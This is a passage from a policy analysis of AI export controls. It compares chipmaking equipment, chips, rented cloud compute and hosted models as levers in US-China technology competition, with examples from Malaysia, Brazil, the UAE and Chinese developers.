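| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI supercomputer | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips | Opened July 2025 |
| South Korea | Purchases by the government and large companies | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips | Announced October 2025 |

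All of these plans predate the June order, so it didn't cause them, but it gave governments a better argument for funding them. The German, British and Korean projects use Nvidia chips. They replace a service that an American company can switch off with hardware that it can't easily take back, but their owners will still depend on the United States for new chips.

Chips alone also don't replace a hosted model. If a trillion-weight model needs 16 chips of this class, JUPITER could run about 1,500 copies, but Germany would still need a model whose weights it could hold. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a European government that wants to depend on neither the US nor China has to accept a weaker model or pay for a better one.

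The US government has made a similar argument about an American supplier, Anthropic, which the Pentagon blacklisted as a supply-chain risk over the company's limits on military use. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. If a supplier's lasting influence over its model is a danger to the Pentagon, it is a greater danger to a German ministry, which has no power over the company or the US government.

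### Offering access as a reward

Washington also uses access to AI to win customers and allies. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program for exporting complete AI systems. Groups of American companies propose packages that include chips, data center equipment, models, security and applications, and the government can help finance those it selects. Tan describes the administration's broader policy aim as hooking foreign buyers into American technology.

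Buyers of a complete package don't have to assemble the parts themselves, but they depend on American companies for every part. Before June 2026, a seller could have called the risk of losing access to the model theoretical.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) received particularly good terms. On July 10, 2026, BIS announced that the UAE's government and certain companies could receive advanced AI chips and servers without a licence. The UAE reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. BIS also cited the country's military partnership with the United States, so the decision rewarded military cooperation as well as careful handling of chips.

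Malaysia's position worsened four months later, when suppliers to its own data center companies began to need licences that suppliers to the approved companies in Abu Dhabi don't need. Other governments may reasonably conclude that they can bargain for better access, but that Washington can change the terms at short notice.

China's main offer is open-weight models. ChinaTalk says this openness has earned Chinese developers trust and users around the world, at some cost in revenue. Chinese companies also sell cloud services abroad, as Huawei does in Brazil.

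Brazil has tried to use both countries' offers. In August 2026 it announced R$2.5 billion for AI, including R$1 billion for a supercomputer in the northeast and a partnership with a large Chinese company, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026). It divided its supercomputer projects between China and the United States, according to La República's *Brasil crea iniciativa de supercomputadoras con IA* (2026). The November rule then made the American projects less certain, because it could affect the government's purchase of a supercomputer.

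### Do restrictions push customers to Chinese suppliers?

Opponents often warn that the controls drive customers to China. Tan explains how this might happen with rented computing. A data center spends money and loses customers when it checks tenants for the US government, so a foreign operator might prefer Chinese chips, which don't require these checks.

China currently doesn't have enough chips to take many of these customers. The 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for Southeast Asia would exceed Huawei's estimated 2026 output by more than a quarter in computing power. Each chip that Huawei exports is one fewer for Chinese companies. Tan describes the shortage of Chinese AI chips for export as severe.

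The best example of a foreign customer turning to Huawei only weakly supports the warning. Serpro, the Brazilian state company that runs many of the government's computer systems, is negotiating to install Huawei's Ascend chips. But it tested them in November 2025, a year before the American rule, and says its plan to use several suppliers predates the restrictions. It will also keep buying from Nvidia and test chips from two other makers, according to Veja's *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial*.

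Buying from Huawei may also contribute to American chip restrictions. Huawei's cloud business was one reason for putting Brazil on the American list, so a government that buys from Huawei to protect itself may find Nvidia's chips harder to get, which would make it need Huawei more than before.

In the short run, the November rule probably sends more business to American clouds than to Chinese ones. A start-up in São Paulo that can't wait for its local provider's licence can rent from Amazon the same day. This keeps the start-up away from Huawei but increases dependence on American companies, which worries governments.

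The warning is much more convincing for models. Moonshot can give a model to a million new users without exporting any chips, because the users run it on hardware they already have or rent. A customer who loses access to a hosted American model can therefore switch to a Chinese one within days. Beijing could weaken this advantage by turning the October draft into a strict licensing requirement for new open-weight releases.

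Chinese chips may become a real alternative later. If Huawei reaches the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents projected for 2030 in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, it could supply large data centers abroad as well as at home. Tan says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. Many of those contracts would come up for renewal around the time Huawei had chips to spare.

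## Chips, rented computing and hosted models compared as levers

Customers can replace some controlled products much faster than others. A company that loses a hosted model can switch to another within days, while Chinese chip factories will probably have no domestic substitute for ASML's best machines before 2030. Controls on equipment, chips, rented compute and hosted models also differ in other ways, including speed and precision. Most of the differences depend on how many steps separate the denied product from a working AI system, and on whether the customer or the supplier holds that product.

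### The four controls side by side

Heim and Egan (2023) compared chips with rented compute in a comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. The table below covers all four controls and includes the events of 2026.

| | Chipmaking equipment | Chips | Rented compute | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the rival feels it | Years | Months to years | Days after the provider acts | Hours |
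| Can the supplier take back what it has provided? | No, but it can stop parts and servicing | No | Yes, except for models already downloaded | Yes, except for answers already given |
| How precisely can a government aim it? | At a factory or a type of machine | At a country, a buyer or a speed of chip | At a tenant and an amount of compute | At an account or a kind of question |
| What can the supplier observe? | Sales and service visits | Sales, but little after delivery | The amount and pattern of use | The content of requests |
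| Who must enforce it? | Toolmakers in several countries | Chip sellers, server makers and customs officers | Data centers, many of them foreign | The developer |
| How does it leak? | Sales from countries without the same control | Smuggling | Intermediaries, split orders and exempt uses | False accounts and resellers |
| What replaces the thing denied? | Older machines, later Chinese ones | Huawei's chips or rentals | Owned chips or rentals elsewhere | Another hosted model or an open-weight one |

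Controls on chipmaking equipment take effect most slowly because they act furthest from the finished AI system. A chip ban constrains a rival only when its plans require more chips than it already owns. Customers who rent computing or use hosted models have no such stock to fall back on if they lose access.

A government can lift any of these controls in a day, but it is harder to withdraw what it has already allowed. Heim and Egan found that a government had no way to change how chips were used after export, and the November rule has given it one only where data centers comply.

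How precisely a supplier can restrict use depends on how often it makes a decision. A chip seller decides once, based on what the buyer says it will do with the chips. A cloud company can reconsider a customer at any time. A model developer's software checks every request, so it can refuse to help with hacking but still answer a question about tax. Restricting a particular group of people is harder. In June, Anthropic could exclude foreigners only by excluding everyone.

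A developer also sees more than a cloud company or a chipmaker does. Nvidia cannot observe how customers use a chip it has sold, and a cloud company can run a job without reading it, but a hosted model has to process the text of a question to answer it. This let Anthropic describe in detail the 2025 attacks by hackers it linked to the Chinese state. Cody notes that human operators stepped in only four to six times in each cycle of the attack.

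Controls are easiest to enforce when the companies are few and answer to the government imposing the controls. The leading American model developers meet both conditions. Chip toolmakers are also few, but they answer to several governments. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* noted in December 2022 that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could make substitutes for some restricted American tools within months, so Washington needed both countries to impose similar controls. Controls on data centers are harder still to enforce, because there are many data centers and most of those with Chinese tenants are foreign.

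Hiding the identity of a customer who rents computing or uses a hosted model is usually cheaper than hiding a shipment of chips. But customers who are caught lose their access, while a company that bought smuggled chips in China keeps them.

### A developer with 100,000 chips

To illustrate the difference in timing, suppose a Chinese developer owns 40,000 chips and rents 60,000 abroad. It plans to buy another 2,500 a month, or 30,000 a year, and keep its rentals the same.

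| | Day one | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100,000 | 130,000 | 160,000 | 220,000 |
| Ban on chip sales | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| End to rentals | 40,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 |
| Both | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Ban on hosted models | 100,000 | 130,000 | 160,000 | 220,000 |

A ban on chip sales doesn't affect the 100,000 chips (the stock), but it stops the 2,500 a month (the flow). Nothing changes on the first day. After two years the developer is missing 60,000 chips, as many as it would have lost immediately if its rentals had ended. The total computing time lost to the sales ban takes four years to catch up:

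- Sales ban: the shortfall grows from 0 to 120,000 chips, an average of 60,000 over four years, or 240,000 chip-years
- End to rentals: 60,000 chips × 4 years = 240,000 chip-years

Losing access to rented chips hurts a developer most in the middle of a training run. A run that needs 90 days on all 100,000 chips would need 225 days on the remaining 40,000, if it ran equally efficiently.

Under a ban on hosted models, the developer would keep all its chips but lose a tool its engineers may use to write code and a source of answers to train on. It could run an open-weight model instead. Twenty-five copies of Kimi K3, at 64 chips each, would use 1,600 chips, or 1.6% of the developer's total.

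The sales ban has this large an effect only if the developer can't rent the extra 2,500 chips a month. If the developer can rent them, it still reaches 220,000 chips in four years, and the ban changes only what it pays and who owns the machines. Alibaba and ByteDance responded to the chip controls in a similar way.

China as a whole depends less on rentals than this developer does, since it rents only about a third of its compute for training leading models. ChinaTalk measures the effect of losing rentals as a delay in when China reaches a given amount of compute. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the November rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay at the end of 2028. If that rate holds throughout the range, the six months in the article's title correspond to stopping roughly half of the rentals. The biggest unknown in the model is how much rented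 compute the rule will stop, because that depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many tenants hide behind intermediaries.

The delay is in compute. ChinaTalk expects a shorter delay in the quality of Chinese models, because developers can learn from existing American models.

### Watching and cutting off

A government can benefit from controlling a network even if it never cuts anyone off. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied networks in which much of the world's business passes through a few hubs. A government with power over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

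A government has power over a hub only if it has legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions that can use that control. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium through which nearly all large banks send each other payment instructions. The United States and its allies have used SWIFT both to monitor payments and to cut countries off. On the internet, the United States collected enormous amounts of information from American companies but lacked the institutions to make those companies exclude other countries.

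Equipment and chip sales mainly give the US government a chokepoint, where it can cut off supply. ASML and Nvidia are hubs in the sense that buyers have few alternatives, but the government gets little information from a machine in a Chinese factory or a chip in a Chinese data center.

Rented compute could let the United States both monitor users and cut them off, but it can rarely do both in the same place. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have roughly 70% of the world market for on-demand cloud computing. American surveillance and data laws apply to these companies wherever their buildings are, so American access now depends more on the company than on the location. Washington can monitor Chinese tenants in Virginia but has little legal power to cut them off, as was the case with the internet.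 In Johor, where most of the operators with Chinese tenants aren't American, it can threaten the operators' chip supply but sees only what they disclose.

Of the three levers, hosted models allow the closest monitoring of users and the fastest cut-off, but they may not meet either of Farrell and Newman's conditions. One is legal authority over the hub, and the authority for the June order was doubtful. The other is that the hub must be hard to avoid. Farrell and Newman give oil as an example of a market with too many suppliers to have a single point of control. The market for AI models looks more like oil than like SWIFT, since a customer that loses Claude can turn to OpenAI or Moonshot.

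A government also can't watch a user it has cut off, so it has to choose between the two for each target. If the 2025 hackers had run an open-weight model on their own servers, Anthropic would not have seen any of their activity.

### Is it inconsistent to ban sales and allow rentals?

Supporters of cloud controls say it makes no sense to bar a Chinese company from buying a chip but let it use the same chip over a network. Tan calls this the core rationale for the controls. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls.

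The usual reply is that renting out a chip is safer than selling it. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argued that a seller permanently loses control of a chip, while a cloud provider can shut off remote access at any stage and check for links to the Chinese military. It added that American cloud companies would earn money from the rentals, on top of what Nvidia earned from the chips. A government that wants to be able to cut off access can therefore consistently ban sales and allow rentals.

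Triolo addresses the military purpose of the controls in The Cairo Review, writing that there is no evidence that Chinese companies with military links would consider using foreign clouds for sensitive work. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through clouds in other countries. This weakens Triolo's point but doesn't refute it, because state-linked entities don't necessarily have military links.

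The effect of cutting off rented chips depends on what the customer uses them for. A company that rents chips to serve a model to its customers loses the service when the provider cuts it off, but a company that rents them for training needs them only until the model is finished. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says, citing the White House, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. Moonshot has since published the weights, so cutting off its access to those servers would not disable the model.

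RAND's reply is convincing for running models but weak for training them. A policy based on it would let Chinese companies rent chips to run models but not rent large clusters to train them. The November rule doesn't make this distinction, partly because operators can't yet reliably tell the two uses apart.

BIS is also inconsistent in the other direction. It reviews both H200 sales to buyers in mainland China and large rentals case by case. Tang and Tran warn that the conditions attached to the H200 sales are hard to audit once the chips are in China. If the aim is to keep the ability to cut off access, BIS should be more lenient towards rentals than towards these sales.

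### Can a government cut off access only once?

Tan also presents the main argument for restraint, that the United States can "pull this lever only once". Under this argument, if it ends rentals now, China will put more effort into its own chips, and the threat won't be available in a later crisis. Lawfare raised the same worry about the chip controls in 2022, asking whether Washington had squandered its future leverage.

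Farrell and Newman's theory supports the argument. Companies stay with a hub because everyone else uses it, and they leave when the drawbacks of staying outweigh the benefits. The more a government exploits its hubs, the more others look for ways around them. Farrell and Newman cite the 2018 American decision to cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which appears to have made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

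The best answer to this argument is that China was already trying to replace foreign chips with its own. It has spent more than $150 billion since 2014 on building a domestic chip industry, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article that favors controls. The spending figure rests on that article, but the 2014 starting date is well established. Holding back would therefore preserve less leverage than the argument assumes.

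The United States tightened its chip controls in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and China was still importing billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips before the last of these rounds. This is also evidence against the argument that a lever can be used only once. That argument holds only if the rival can switch to a substitute, so it is weakest for chipmaking equipment, where China has no good substitute, and strongest for hosted models, where customers can find one in days.

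Rentals fall between chips and hosted models. Waiting to end them has an unusual advantage, because a government can cut off more chips at once if its rival is renting more by then. Before the November rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis had predicted that the overseas leases of China's largest cloud companies would double by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, according to ChinaTalk. A later cut-off would have removed more compute, but Chinese developers would have kept every model they trained in the meantime.

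In 2023 Heim and Egan advised BIS to stop only listed companies from renting large amounts of compute. They argued that wider limits could safely wait, because American developers would reach each new generation of models first. The government would then learn of serious dangers before China could build anything similar, and could end rentals quickly. This plan needs a long American lead. The best Chinese models are only four to eight months behind, so the warning would come late, and a 90-day grace period like the one in the November rule would use up three of those months.

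The countries that host data centers are probably a bigger concern than China. Farrell and Newman quote the political scientist Daniel Drezner's view that American power over networks is most likely to erode if allies decide that Washington is abusing it, since allies can build alternatives. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found some evidence that host countries make their own choices. In October 2023 they counted the data centers of the six largest American and Chinese cloud companies worldwide. Countries with a history of conflict with the United States or China were much less likely to host that power's clouds, even after allowing for trade. This correlation predates the controls on rentals, so it doesn't show how Malaysia will react to them.

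### Does access keep a rival dependent?

Nvidia and its supporters argue that China will stay dependent on American technology as long as it can buy it. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) warns that cutting China off from American chips will push it to develop its own. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains how the Trump administration turned this idea into policy. If the United States permits only chips below a fixed speed, Huawei gets the whole Chinese market once it can match that speed. A "sliding scale" would let Nvidia sell better chips as Huawei improves. The decision to allow H200 sales in January 2026 fits this approach.

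Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* reports that they trained 100 of 103 models in a single year on American hardware. The article uses this figure to argue against chip sales to China, because American chips helped those developers catch up. Chinese developers can depend on American chipmakers and still compete with those companies' other customers.

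Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia may not last. Developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and must rewrite some of it to use another chip. Just Security points out that Huawei is working on ways to run CUDA on other companies' chips, and that such tools could eventually free Chinese developers from Nvidia. Tang and Tran see no sign that allowing H200 sales has changed China's push for self-sufficiency.

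The argument is more persuasive when applied to renting. RAND notes that companies replace chips only every three to four years, while each cloud contract renewal is a chance to negotiate. A developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia also keeps writing software for CUDA, as it would if it owned them. Just Security similarly recommends renting out compute or exporting models and applications if Washington wants lasting influence.

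Dependence gives a government leverage only if others believe it will cut them off. Because an actual cut-off gives customers a reason to leave, the most promising approach is to threaten one and accept a concession for not carrying it out. The 2025 truce over rare earths was a trade of this kind, but the United States gave up only a restriction it had just imposed, which required no dependence on rented chips.

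### Can a border stop chips but not software?

Cody argues that controls work on chips but not on models, because models are files, whereas chips are heavy, come from a handful of producers and can't be smuggled in large numbers. He cites a 2013 agreement among the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate export controls, to restrict software for breaking into computers. The definition of that software was so vague that it covered the tools security companies use to test their customers' defenses, and the US Commerce Department had to withdraw its proposed rule.

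The first half of the argument is too strong. Border controls raised the price of chips and limited how many reached China, but they didn't stop large-scale smuggling.

A supplier can't take back chips it has sold or model weights it has released. Rented chips and hosted models stay with the supplier, and a hosted model's customers never receive its weights.

Stealing a hosted model's weights would turn it into the file Cody describes. ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese developers will try harder to steal American weights now that they are losing access to rented chips. A model that took months to train could be copied out of the country in minutes, so a hosted model's security depends largely on how well its developer guards its servers.

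### How the controls depend on each other

The November rule gives Washington power over a Malaysian data center only because it uses chips under American control. If an operator in Johor used only Huawei's chips, the rule on rentals wouldn't apply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that BIS can also make limits on cloud access a condition of a chip licence, and most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia have needed one since November.

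The rental rule therefore depends on China's shortage of its own chips, and that shortage depends partly on the equipment controls. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire says developers can make up for slower chips, within limits, by using more of them. Huawei's 910C is rated at three-quarters of an H100. If the developer in the example rented 60,000 H100s, it would need 80,000 910Cs instead, almost a fifth of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. One developer could manage that, but replacing all 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk says Chinese companies rent for advanced training would take about 16 months of Huawei's entire output.

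Chip controls in turn need a rule on rentals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that these controls assume a government can stop restricted buyers from getting the same computing power through a cloud, but provide no means of doing so. Ending rentals also gives the United States more to bargain with. Tan argues that a licence for chips slightly better than China's own is worth more to Beijing when Chinese companies can't rent much better ones abroad.

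Of the three levers, bans on hosted models depend most on the other controls. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on rented chips and then released it to everyone, including people Washington might want to keep away from American models. A government that bans a hosted model but allows such rentals helps supply the replacement. Stopping the rentals now would slow the next replacement, but Kimi K3 would still be available.

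ChinaTalk points out that compute controls still matter after a rival has copied or stolen a model, because the rival needs chips to run it. With too few chips, a Chinese company that stole a leading American model could use it for its own research or for hacking, but couldn't offer it to hundreds of millions of customers.
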